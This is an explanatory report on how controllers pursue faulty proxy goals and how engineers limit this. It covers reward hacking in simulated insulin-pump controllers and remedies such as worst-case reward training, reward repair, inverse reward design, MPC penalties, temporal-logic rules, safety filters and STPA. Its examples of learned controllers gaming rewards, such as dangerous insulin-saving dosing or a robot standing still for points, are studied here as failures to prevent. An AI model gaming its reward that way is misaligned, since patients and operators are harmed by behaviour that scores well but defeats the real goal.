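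Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best strength by checking the true reward, which an operator of a real pump can't do. Their formula could help an operator choose a strength from the correlation instead. If the correlation were 0.9, the formula would give a strength of about 0.022, close to the tested value of 0.025, which reached −50.9. To estimate the correlation, an operator could ask clinicians to score a sample of past records, though the estimate would be only as accurate as their scores.

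The method is also limited by the trusted policy. If that policy regularly does something dangerous, the penalty makes it harder for the controller to learn not to do it.

### Optimising against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues use the same information more cautiously. They assume that the true reward has a certain correlation with the proxy under the reference policy, and consider every reward that fits this description. The program finds the one under which the current controller does worst, adjusts the controller to do better on it, and repeats. If $g$ is the controller's gain on the proxy in standard deviations, its worst possible change in true reward, also in standard deviations, is

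$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

For a correlation of 0.8, a gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 1, the new formula guarantees a true gain of 0.8, compared with 0.5 under the theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues. If $\chi^2$ is 4, both formulas allow a loss of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the new one is much sharper only when the controller has stayed fairly close to the reference policy.

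The worst reward gives low scores to whatever the new controller does more often than the reference policy, to the extent that the proxy reward doesn't account for the increase. If an insulin controller reaches a glucose of 250 mg/dL twice as often as the reference policy does, the worst reward will probably give that level a low score. The controller can therefore learn to avoid high glucose somewhat, even though no one programmed it to treat high glucose as harmful.

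In the insulin simulation and four other tests, this method achieved better worst-case results than the earlier penalty and comparable results on the true reward. This is partly to be expected, since only this method trains for the worst case. The benefit matters most if the true reward is unlike the one the researchers had in mind.

Some of the improvement came from longer training of the network that compares the two policies. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier work had trained this network too little, so controllers still entered situations that the reference policy never reached. Training it for longer made the earlier method safer as well.

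Operators again need a reference policy, and they have to choose the correlation. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. For insulin, that value was 0.9.

The correlation sets no limit in situations that the reference policy never reaches, so Liu and colleagues excluded simulated runs that entered such situations from the worst-case scores and separately reported how often the situations occurred. They found none in the insulin tests, but warn that their network may have missed rare ones. Users of an insulin pump would worry about rare events such as severe low blood sugar.

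They also tested a narrower version, in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known considerations. This version has a practical advantage, because an engineer can see from the worst weights which consideration the controller is most likely to sacrifice. Its advantage shrank when the true reward included a consideration missing from the list. They did not use it for insulin, because choosing the right combination of health measures would have required knowing what clinicians wanted.

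### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Clinicians may find it easier to pick the better of two results than to write a formula. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses such judgements to correct a proxy instead of replacing it. In each round, the program trains a controller on the current reward and pairs its runs with runs of a reference policy. Someone chooses the better run in each pair. The program fits a correction to those choices, adds it to the original proxy, and starts the next round.

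The fitting relies on a standard formula for the chance that a person prefers run A to run B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Suppose the proxy gives 10 points to a run that saves insulin but leaves glucose high, and 8 points to a run of the reference policy. The formula then predicts an 88% chance that a clinician will prefer the insulin-saving run. If the clinician prefers the reference run, the program could reverse the prediction by subtracting 4 points from the insulin-saving run or adding 4 to the reference run.

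The method favours subtracting points, on the assumption that faulty rewards usually overrate bad behaviour, and because adding points to the reference run would also reward the reference policy's mistakes. It is designed to leave the reward unchanged where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly. Both tendencies weaken over the rounds, in case the assumption about overrating is wrong.

It is wrong for insulin, where the proxy's main fault is that it penalises good treatment for its cost. The repaired reward still produced better controllers than the alternatives, which included learning a reward from comparisons alone and staying close to the reference policy. It also needed fewer comparisons. In all four simulations, the resulting controllers did better than the reference policy, which for insulin imitated a few expert demonstrations.

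When the researchers kept training an insulin controller on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repair, its true performance eventually declined. This was probably because the comparisons had covered only the behaviour of earlier controllers, and longer training led to new behaviour. Performance did not decline in the same test of the repaired rewards for traffic and pandemic control. An operator who repairs a reward this way would need to keep checking it as long as the controller keeps learning.

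The amount of work required from people is also uncertain, because a program generated the answers from the true reward, with some random errors. Each insulin run lasted 5,760 steps, and a clinician comparing two records of that length might judge by the average, the worst night or the last few days. The method also has to produce bad runs before anyone can reject them, which is harmless in a simulator but could harm patients.

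### Inferring the goal from operators' records

Plants keep years of records that could show what operators want without anyone having to ask them. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the recorded behaviour. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply this method to chemical processes in *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assuming that the controllers in the records were optimal or close to it.

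In their model, the probability of a sequence of control moves rises exponentially with its total reward, so a sequence worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely. The program looks for the reward that makes the recorded sequences most likely. To do so it trains two networks against each other. One proposes control moves, and the other estimates whether a given move came from the records:

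$$D = \frac{e^{r(x,u)}}{e^{r(x,u)}+\pi(u\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the state of the plant, $u$ the move, $r$ the learned reward and $\pi$ the probability that the current controller makes that move. If $e^r$ is 0.3 and the controller makes the move 10% of the time, $D$ is 0.75. The move looks more like those in the records than like the controller's own, so training makes the controller choose it more often. When the two networks can no longer improve, $r$ is the estimate of the goal.

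Plant records mix data from different modes, which can mean different setpoints, raw materials or even equipment sizes. A program that ignored this might learn a goal that suits none of the modes. Lin and colleagues add a hidden variable for the mode, so that one controller can act differently in each. They tested the method on a stirred-tank reactor and a bioreactor, and report that it could handle mixed data.

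The method's weak point is its assumption that past control was nearly optimal. Occasional random mistakes do limited harm because the model gives poor moves a small but nonzero probability, but repeated mistakes are more serious. The group controller at Sayano-Shushenskaya took turbines through not-recommended zones 210 times. Because these crossings were so frequent and usually had no visible consequences, a program that learned from the records would infer that they were acceptable.

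Much of the data in a modern plant also comes from automatic controllers, so it reflects the controllers' targets more than the operators' wishes. Records from a Spanish solar farm before the 2025 blackout would show that the plant kept closely to its set power factor. Inverse reinforcement learning would accurately recover that goal from the records, and the next controller would be trained to pursue it.

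Even perfect records can fit several goals. For example, the logbooks of the output-and-wear machine's operators fit "maximise output" and "maximise output minus wear" equally well. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) lists this ambiguity as a known weakness of inferring rewards from demonstrations.

### Inverse reward design

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, deals with this ambiguity directly. It treats the reward that an engineer wrote as evidence about the goal, not as the goal itself. The engineer presumably chose a reward that works in the situations they had in mind. A possible true reward is therefore more credible if the written reward leads to good results under it in those situations:

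$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto e^{\beta \times (\text{true value of the behaviour it leads to})}$$

The number $\beta$ expresses how reliable the engineer is. Suppose an engineer who knows the machine only at outputs up to 90 writes "maximise output". The program considers three possible true rewards:

| Possible true reward | Value at 90 | Value at 95 | Value at 120 |
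|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 90 | 95 | 120 |
| Output minus wear | 90 | 92.5 | 30 |
| Minus output | −90 | −95 | −120 |

In the familiar range, the written reward leads to an output of 90. That result is good under the first two possibilities and terrible under the third, so the program practically rules out the third. It can't tell which of the other two is correct. A cautious controller then compares each setting's lower value under those two and picks the setting where it is highest. That setting is 95, which guarantees at least 92.5 under either possibility and is also the true optimum. A penalty for leaving the familiar range would have kept the controller at 90 or below.

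The program gets this answer only if somebody has put wear on the list, with a roughly correct formula. Otherwise, it would set the machine to 120. Operators would have to think of the missing consideration in advance, although they wouldn't have to know its weight or whether it matters.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* raises a different objection, that inverse reward design assumes the written reward already leads to nearly optimal behaviour where the engineer intended to use it. The insulin proxy does not meet this condition, because it led to dangerous dosing in the simulator it was written for. Inverse reward design is better suited to a reward that has worked well for years in a plant that is about to change, such as one that will receive a new feedstock.

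### Who writes the true reward

The researchers who wrote the true rewards for the insulin experiments disagreed about whether the real goal was health or cost, and neither choice is absurd. A patient who pays for insulin cares about both, and that patient should decide how much cost counts against risk, since a simulator can't determine this.

The measure of health risk is a proxy calculated from glucose. If it leaves out something that matters to patients, every controller in these experiments could score well and still share the same fault. SERVE-HF found a fault of that kind only because it counted deaths as well as pauses in breathing. A simulated patient has only the outcomes that its programmers included.

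The size of the failures is also weak evidence about real pumps. Researchers chose these test cases because the proxies were known to fail, and Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training so that reward hacking would occur when they applied no remedy. That is sensible for comparing remedies, but the eightfold increase in risk reflects these choices and does not estimate the effect of a typical faulty reward.

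Researchers could check part of this without treating patients. They could show clinicians pairs of simulated glucose records, ask which patient they would rather be responsible for, and count how often the "true" reward is higher for the record they chose. If it were often lower, a remedy's high score in the simulator would be weaker evidence that it helps patients.

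## Design methods: limits, priorities and rules over time

When past records don't reveal an operator's goal reliably, somebody has to write it down. Process engineers have long done this with setpoints, limits and penalties. Newer methods let them rank their aims, set deadlines, or check each action before the controller carries it out.

### The MPC problem

MPC is the standard industrial way to combine several aims. A survey cited by Seborg and colleagues (2011), in the textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control*, counted over 4,500 applications by the end of 1999. The MPC score given earlier covered only missed setpoints and abrupt moves. The full problem that the controller solves at each step also includes limits:

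$$\min_{\Delta u}\ \sum_{j=1}^{P}(y_j-r_j)^TQ\,(y_j-r_j)+\sum_{j=0}^{M-1}\Delta u_j^TR\,\Delta u_j+\sum_{j=1}^{P}s_j^TW s_j$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad u_{\min}\le u_j\le u_{\max},\qquad y_{\min}-s_j\le y_j\le y_{\max}+s_j,\qquad s_j\ge 0$$

| Part | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gives $y_j$ | Predicts each measured quantity from past and planned moves |
| Prediction horizon | $P$ | How many steps ahead the controller looks |
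| Control horizon | $M$ | How many moves it plans, typically 5 to 20 |
| Objective function | The first formula | Adds up missed setpoints ($r_j$), abrupt moves ($\Delta u_j$) and broken limits, with weights $Q$, $R$ and $W$ |
| Hard constraints | Limits on $u_j$ | What valves and pumps can physically do |
| Soft constraints | Limits on $y_j$ | What the operator wants, with a slack $s_j$ for any excess |

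Limits on measured quantities are usually soft so that the controller can respond when a disturbance breaks them. Suppose a disturbance pushes a temperature to 190 °C when its limit is 185 °C. No valve can bring it back within one step, so with a hard limit the control problem has no solution. With a soft limit, the controller can still look for the best way to bring the temperature back down.

A limit in the formula also applies to the predicted temperature, not the real one. If the model predicts 185 and the thermometer reads 190, the usual correction adds the 5-degree difference to later predictions, and the controller cuts the heat. By then the real temperature has already crossed the limit, although the predicted temperature stayed within it.

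In model predictive control (MPC), many quantities have a target range instead of a setpoint. Seborg and colleagues describe this as the usual practice, with setpoints kept for quantities such as acidity that must stay near one value. If any tank level between 30% and 70% is acceptable, a range reflects what the operator wants more accurately than a setpoint of 50%, and it gives the controller more freedom to pursue other aims.

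### How large a penalty must be

Suppose a furnace's temperature is $150+u$, where $u$ is the fuel setting and can be at most 60. Each unit of $u$ earns a profit of 2. The operator wants at most 185 °C, and an engineer writes this as a soft limit with a penalty of $w$ for each degree above it. The controller maximises

$$2u - w\,\max(0,\ 150+u-185)$$

With $w=1$, stopping at the limit ($u=35$) scores 70 and full power ($u=60$) scores 120 − 25 = 95, so the controller runs at 210 °C. With $w=3$, full power scores only 45, and the controller stops at 185 °C. If the product's price then rises so that each unit of $u$ earns 4, stopping at the limit scores 140 and full power scores 240 − 75 = 165. The furnace goes back to 210 °C, even though the limit and the penalty have not changed.

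The general rule follows from what one more unit of $u$ adds to the score. Below the limit it adds the profit $p$. Above the limit it adds $p-wa$, where $a$ is the number of degrees by which each unit warms the furnace. The controller stops at the limit only if this is negative:

$$w > \frac{p}{a}$$

The penalty for each degree above the limit must exceed the profit from that degree. If profit per degree falls as the furnace gets hotter, the first degree above the limit adds the most profit, so a fixed penalty per degree that exceeds this profit is also large enough for every further degree.

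In optimisation theory, a limit's Lagrange multiplier is the amount by which the best achievable score would rise if the limit were relaxed by one degree. A penalty larger than this is called exact, and under it the controller breaks the limit only when it cannot stay within it.

Finding the multiplier is harder in a real plant, because it changes with prices, disturbances and whichever other limits the plant has reached. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) requires a penalty above the largest multiplier in any state the plant might reach, but notes that this number is difficult to calculate. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that a large penalty can do harm too, so engineers can't safely avoid the calculation by choosing a huge one. *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability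 and Performance* says that the degree of softness is usually chosen by trial and error.

The textbook formula squares the excess instead of counting it degree by degree. In the furnace, a squared penalty $w(T-185)^2$ leads to an excess of $p/(2w)$ degrees:

| Profit per unit | $w$ | Temperature with a linear penalty (°C) | Temperature with a squared penalty (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 210 | 186.0 |
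| 2 | 3 | 185 | 185.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 210 | 185.7 |
| 4 | 100 | 185 | 185.02 |

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) prove in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* that, in general, if breaking a limit brings any gain, no finite squared penalty holds the limit exactly, and the excess shrinks only in proportion to $1/w$. A linear penalty can hold the limit exactly, but in the furnace it fails completely once the price passes a threshold. For a limit that can tolerate a small excess, the squared penalty seems safer, because an error in the price leads to an excess of about one degree rather than 25.

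An engineer can allow for the excess by setting a lower limit. Gatzke and Doyle found in *Model Predictive Control of a Granulation System Using Soft Output Constraints* that soft limits had to be much tighter than the real ones to control their process effectively. The engineer can also set the penalty $w$ to 1.5 times the current profit, which makes it 3 before the price rise and 6 after it, and the furnace stays at 185. But the engineer has to foresee that price matters, and in a plant with twenty valves the gain from breaking a limit depends on more than one price.

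### Strict priority

Ranking the aims removes the need to compare profit with degrees. The controller first makes the violation of the most important limit as small as possible. It then reduces the violation of the next limit as far as it can without making the first one worse, and continues down the list. Profit comes last:

$$V_1^*=\min V_1,\qquad V_2^*=\min V_2\ \text{ while } V_1=V_1^*,\qquad \dots,\qquad \max\,(\text{profit})\ \text{ while every } V_i=V_i^*$$

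Here $V_i$ is the total violation of the limit ranked $i$. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because words in a dictionary are also ordered by their second letters only if their first letters match. In the furnace, any $u$ up to 35 gives zero violation, and 35 is the most profitable of these values, so the temperature is 185 whether a unit earns 2, 4 or 400.

Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues (2001), in *Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling*, tested this on a simulated refinery column that separates gasoline from diesel. They gave each of nine limits its own rank. Gasoline quality came before diesel quality because they assumed gasoline was worth more, and high production came before saving energy. Each limit applied at several future steps, which were also ranked, so the list grew to 185 levels.

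Solving 185 problems one after another would be slow, so Vada and colleagues calculated penalty weights that produce the same priority order in a single problem. Only six of the 185 weights exceeded the minimum of 1, and the largest was about 114. Even the 78 highest-ranked levels all had a weight of 1. After a simulated disturbance, the controller had to exceed the limits ranked second, third and ninth, but it was back within all of them two steps, or one minute, later.

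The single problem determines only how far each limit must give way. A separate calculation then runs the plant within the relaxed limits, so its objective function cannot override them. Hajieghrary and colleagues studied the shortcut of combining the ranked limits and performance in one weighted score. In simulated driving, a weight that reproduced the ranking was typically no longer valid by the next step. The common practice of making each rank's weight ten times the next was also a poor guide, because the calculated weights were nearly equal in nine of eleven types of traffic situation.

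Cars need to approximate a ranking with weights because they replan 10 to 100 times a second. A refinery column that replans every 30 seconds has time to solve ten problems in order, one for each of nine ranks and one for performance. Process plants therefore have less reason to use the approximation.

Strict priority has a drawback when a high-ranking limit can't be met. Suppose a fault raises the furnace's temperature to $190+u$. Even with no fuel ($u=0$), the furnace is 5 degrees above its 185 °C limit, and any fuel makes the violation worse, so the controller stops all production. This is right if the limit protects people, but if it protects the product's colour, the operator might prefer to sell a slightly worse product. A strict ranking can't represent this preference, because it gives up any amount of a lower aim for the smallest gain in a higher one.

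According to Vada and colleagues, several commercial MPC products drop the lowest-ranked limits when they cannot meet all of them. The controller can then find a solution, but nothing keeps the plant close to the dropped limits.

A badly worded top priority can also prevent lower priorities from affecting the choice of setting. If the first aim is "as close as possible to 180 °C", only $u=30$ achieves it. Changing that aim to "at most 185 °C" would allow any setting from 0 to 35. Limits and target ranges are therefore better suited to high priorities than setpoints are.

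The Russian standard adopted after the Sayano-Shushenskaya accident in effect gives the turbines' operating zones priority over the control centre's ordinary power requests. On the night of the accident, the power requests took priority.

### Rules with deadlines

A temperature limit applies at every moment, but operators often want something to happen within a certain time. Signal temporal logic (STL) lets them write this as a precise rule. According to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), Maler and Nickovic introduced the language in 2004, and in 2010 Donzé and Maler added robustness, a measure of how strongly a signal satisfies a rule.

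Take the rule "if pressure exceeds 8 bar, it falls below 7 within 30 seconds". Each part of a rule gets a score that is positive when the part is true. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026) and *Signal Temporal Logic Compliant Co-design of Planning and Control* (2025) give the usual way to combine them:

| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| Pressure $p$ is above 8 | $p-8$ |
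| Pressure is below 7 | $7-p$ |
| Not A | Minus the score of A |
| A and B | The lower of the two scores |
| A or B | The higher of the two scores |
| Always A, over a period | The lowest score of A in the period |
| Eventually A, within a period | The highest score of A in the period |

"If A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B". The whole rule therefore has the score

$$\rho=\min_{t}\ \max\Big(8-p(t),\ \max_{t\le t'\le t+30}\big(7-p(t')\big)\Big)$$

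Suppose a gauge takes a reading every 10 seconds, and the rule has to hold from 0 to 30 seconds:

| Time (s) | Pressure (bar) | $8-p$ | Highest $7-p$ from then until 30 s later | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 8.4 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 8.8 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 6.7 | | | |
| 50 | 6.5 | | | |
| 60 | 6.5 | | | |

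The lowest value in the last column is 0.3, so the trace satisfies the rule with 0.3 bar to spare. It would still satisfy the rule if every reading were wrong by up to 0.2 bar. If the pressure at 40 seconds had been 7.2 instead of 6.7, the score would have been −0.2, a violation.

The pressure first exceeded 8 bar at 10 seconds and first read below 7 bar at 40 seconds, so the plant met its deadline with no time to spare. The margin in bar does not measure this, so engineers who care about delays need a separate measure, temporal robustness, which shows how far events could shift in time before the rule fails.

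An MPC controller can treat $\rho\ge 0$ as a constraint or maximize $\rho$. *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025) attributes a weakness of the second option to the score's dependence on the past. If the worst margin so far was 0.1 bar, nothing the controller does next can raise the score above 0.1, so a future margin of 0.5 scores no better than one of 0.2. The paper proposes a score that counts only what the controller can still affect, and it performed better than the usual score in robot simulations.

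Much of the research on STL concerns robots, but *Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) applies it to converting alternating current to direct current. Deadlines would also be useful on a power grid. Spain's 75% rule for reactive power did not specify how fast the response had to be. The grid operator could have relied on and tested a rule such as "whenever voltage exceeds 415 kV, absorb at least 100 Mvar within two seconds".

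### Filters that correct an action

The methods so far build the limits into the controller. A safety filter sits between any controller and the plant, and changes a proposed action as little as possible to make it safe. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) gives the standard form, here for a single action $v$:

$$\min_{v}\ (v-v_{\text{proposed}})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\gamma h$$

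The quantity $h$ is the distance from the limit, such as $185-T$ for the furnace. The condition lets the plant approach the limit, but more slowly the closer it gets. If the action $v$ is a heating rate in degrees a minute and $\gamma$ is 0.2, the condition becomes $v\le0.2\,(185-T)$. Suppose the controller always proposes 3 degrees a minute:

| Temperature (°C) | Highest rate allowed | Rate after the filter |
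|---|---|---|
| 150 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 170 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 175 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 184 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 185 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If the model is right, the filter keeps the temperature from passing 185, whatever the controller's output. It works even when the controller's goal is unknown, which makes it attractive for a learned controller that nobody fully understands.

A filter can spoil the behaviour of a controller that worked well alone. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a filter does not in general preserve the controller's stability and may create new resting points where the plant gets stuck. Integral action causes a related problem. If a PID loop has a setpoint of 190 and the filter holds the furnace at 185, the error persists and the integral term keeps growing. If an operator then lowers the setpoint to 170, the loop keeps commanding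 heat until the accumulated term has unwound.

The standard filter also accounts only for the present moment, so it may not act until a sharp correction is needed. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds an estimate of future corrections, which lets the filter act early. In a collision-avoidance simulation with 100 new starting positions, this roughly halved the total penalty assigned to the corrections.

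A filter changes the controller's actions as little as possible, so a controller with a bad goal still pursues it as far as the limits allow. In the output-and-wear example, a filter that capped output at 115 would let an output-maximising controller run at 115, where wear has already destroyed much of the value.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a limit is one more term in the reward and has the furnace's problem with $w$. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the limit separate. The controller maximises its reward while a second score, the cost, stays below a threshold:

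$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t C_t\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\pi$ is the controller's policy, $R_t$ the reward at step $t$, $C_t$ the cost, $\varepsilon$ the threshold, and $\gamma$ the factor that discounts later steps.

One common training method, Lagrangian relaxation, searches for the penalty automatically. Suppose it starts the furnace at $w=1$ and after each round adds 0.05 for every degree of excess. The first round runs at 210 °C, 25 degrees too hot, so $w$ rises to 2.25 and the controller stops at 185. If profit then doubles to 4, the controller overheats for two more rounds while $w$ rises to 3.5 and then 4.75. The method finds a large enough penalty only after the controller has broken the limit, which does no damage in a simulator. Once training has ended and the penalty is fixed, the controller won't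 adapt to the next price rise.

Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, distinguish methods that guarantee a hard limit from those that only encourage compliance, such as Lagrangian relaxation and penalty terms. Guarantees come from blocking or replacing unsafe actions, much as a filter does, or from a mathematical proof of stability. Su and colleagues caution that even these guarantees may fail in a real grid, because the grid differs from the simulation model and renewable output is uncertain.

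The formula above also limits a total over time, not each moment. Limiting the average excess to 1 degree over an hour would still allow the furnace to run 25 degrees too hot for 2.4 minutes. A limit on the total may be acceptable for a battery's running costs, but Su and colleagues note that most limits in power systems have to hold at every instant.

### Fulfillment Priority Logic

Many designers still arrive at a reward by adjusting weights until the behaviour looks right. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning experts relied on trial and error. Their alternative, Fulfillment Priority Logic (FPL), gives each aim a fulfilment $f$ from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success) and combines these with a power mean:

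$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},\qquad p\le 0$$

The number $p$ sets how much a neglected aim lowers the combined score. If two aims are fulfilled to 0.9 and 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.5. Their power mean is 0.3 at $p=0$, where it becomes the geometric mean, and 0.18 at $p=-1$. As $p$ falls further, the result approaches the lower value, 0.1, so a controller gains most by improving the aim it fulfils least.

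A designer can lower an aim's priority by choosing a positive offset $\delta$ and replacing the aim's fulfilment $f$ with $(f+\delta)/(1+\delta)$. With $\delta=0.5$, a fulfilment of 0 counts as 0.33. The controller then works on the other aims until their values are as high. In a simulated moon landing, El Mabsout and colleagues gave fuel economy an offset of 0.5 and most landing aims 0.1, so that the controller would learn to land before it learned to save fuel.

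The power mean also limits how badly any aim can do. If $n$ aims together score $y$, each has a fulfilment of at least

$$\big(n(y^p-1)+1\big)^{1/p}$$

For two aims, $p=-2$ and a total of 0.9, this gives about 0.82. (The paper states 0.38, which is the correct figure for a total of 0.5.) The guarantee depends on the total the controller actually reaches, and training may not reach 0.9.

El Mabsout and colleagues tested FPL together with a new training algorithm on standard simulated tasks and judged the results by the tasks' original rewards. The table shows the number of training steps needed to reach a set score:

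| Task | With FPL | CrossQ, a recent efficient method | DDPG, the older method it extends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 20,000 | 36,000 | 128,000 |
| Making a one-legged robot hop | 27,400 | 66,600 | 154,400 |

In the hopping task, the standard reward gives one point per step for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. A robot that stands still for 1,000 steps therefore gets about 1,000 points, and many controllers trained without FPL learned to do this. FPL scored standing still at 0.000038, because the robot's parts were not moving forward. After 48,000 steps of training, the average reward over ten runs was 2,289 with FPL and 750 without it.

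This is fair evidence that FPL can prevent one kind of goal divergence, since FPL's designers did not write the original reward used to judge the results. However, they already knew what hopping should look like and included forward movement in their list of aims. FPL also learned faster than other methods but reached a lower final performance, and none of the tests involved a real machine.

Applied to the furnace, FPL removes the dependence on price, but the trade-off between profit and heat now depends on the temperature at which the designer decides the temperature aim has failed completely, and the designer can get this wrong. Suppose the profit aim has a fulfilment of $u/60$, and the temperature aim has a fulfilment of 1 up to 185 °C, which then falls steadily to 0 at 210 °C. With $p=0$, the best setting is exactly 185 °C at any price. If the fulfilment of the temperature aim instead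 reaches 0 at 260 °C, the best setting is 205 °C. El Mabsout and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen fulfilments distort the priorities.

### A limit that nobody stated

At Sayano-Shushenskaya, a rule that a turbine must leave the rough zone within one minute of entering it would have been easy to write in temporal logic. A filter could have enforced the rule, and a strict ranking could have put it above the grid's power request. But Unit 2 could have made 210 quick crossings without breaking it. To cap the number of crossings, somebody would have had to suspect that each one added to the damage.

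The machines in the SERVE-HF trial had the same gap, because their instructions set no limit on over-ventilation, one suspected cause of the extra deaths. A ranking, a deadline or a filter would only have made the machines follow those instructions more strictly. Someone has to identify such a limit, for example through a hazard analysis, before any of these methods can enforce it.

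## Design methods: finding missing goals by hazard analysis

A hazard analysis is a search, usually during design, for the ways a system could cause harm. The older methods concentrate on parts that break. Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in 1961 for the Minuteman missile, when electromechanical parts often failed (Thomas, 2012, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*). To build one, engineers start from an accident, such as a burst hot-water tank, and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each component can fail and work out what would follow. Both methods make it easy to overlook a bad instruction to a working controller, because no component has failed.

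Leveson argues that safety and reliability are different properties. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while releasing poison into the neighbourhood. Operators who prevent an accident by ignoring a bad procedure are unreliable but safe. When parts that all meet their requirements interact to cause an accident, she calls it a component interaction accident.

Besides the Mars Polar Lander, her examples include a British chemical reactor in which a computer controlled the catalyst and water valves. Adding catalyst without water made the temperature rise sharply. The software needed to open the water valve fully before the catalyst valve, and close the catalyst valve fully before the water valve. Its requirements contained neither rule, according to *An STPA Primer* (2013), a tutorial to which Leveson contributed, so a more dependable computer would have carried out the same incomplete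 instructions.

### From losses to constraints

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's alternative, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts look for commands that could do harm and the circumstances in which they would. The standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). The method has four steps, which an insulin pump can illustrate.

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, which for an insulin pump are injury or death from low or high glucose. They then name the hazards, the conditions that could lead to those losses. A pump has at least two: more insulin active in the body than the person needs, and too little insulin for hours.

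Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands and readings that pass between the parts of the system. The clinician and the user choose the settings, the controller commands the pump, and a sensor returns glucose readings. People count as controllers too. The diagram also lists the information each controller needs, which Thomas calls its process model. For the pump, this includes the latest glucose reading, the insulin still active and the food not yet absorbed. A user who enters imaginary carbohydrates makes the pump's process model wrong.

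The third step is to ask four questions about each command. Few commands are dangerous in themselves, so every answer has to include a context.

| Question about "deliver insulin" | Example of an unsafe case | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given? | The pump suspends insulin for hours after exercise | Too little insulin |
| Given when harmful? | The pump doses for a meal that the user entered but did not eat | Too much |
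| Given too early, too late or out of order? | The user enters a meal late, and the pump doses for it after already raising insulin in response | Too much |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long? | The controller keeps to one rate long after the last glucose reading | Too much |

Analysts then look for what could cause each unsafe case. An insulin rate might continue too long because the sensor has lost its connection, a nurse has measured glucose without entering the result, or the designers never included a time limit. Analysts also look for ways a safe command could have no effect. For example, a pump might record a dose as delivered when a blocked tube has kept it from reaching the patient.

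Analysts turn each unsafe case into a requirement that forbids it. In Thomas's example, a train's door controller might open the doors while the train is moving, so the requirement is that it must not do so. That requirement is obvious, but Thomas reports that analysts of spacecraft, air transport and missile defence found others that nobody had considered during normal development.

### Two requirements and the reasons for them

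In a real case from the intensive care trial in Graz and Zurich, insulin continued for too long when the device left four hours between glucose measurements. According to a reading that a nurse took but did not enter, glucose was falling by 24 mg/dL an hour. At that rate it would reach 70 mg/dL just under two hours after the last recorded measurement, so the interval was about twice as long as was safe.

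In the late-meal example, suppose again that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL or covers 10 g of carbohydrate. A user with a glucose of 120 mg/dL eats 30 g, which needs three units. Before the user enters the meal, the controller has already given 1.5 extra units because glucose was rising. If it now gives the full three units for the meal, glucose ends at 60 mg/dL.

| Requirement | Reason | Assumption behind it |
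|---|---|---|
| Without a new reading, the controller must not continue an insulin rate past the time when glucose could reach 70 mg/dL | A rate that suits one glucose level can be dangerous at a lower one | Glucose falls no faster than a stated rate |
| When a user enters a meal late, the controller must subtract the extra insulin it has already given for that meal | Otherwise it doses twice for the same food | The user enters roughly when the meal began |

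The assumptions matter most when somebody changes the design. If the manufacturer approves a faster insulin, glucose may fall more quickly than the designers allowed for, which would make the time limit too long even though nobody has changed it.

The Mars Polar Lander suffered from a change of this kind. Thomas (2018) notes in the slides *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions* that the landing software was originally meant to start after the legs had unfolded. The team later decided to start it earlier to reduce the load on the processor, so it was already running when the unfolding legs produced their false touchdown signal.

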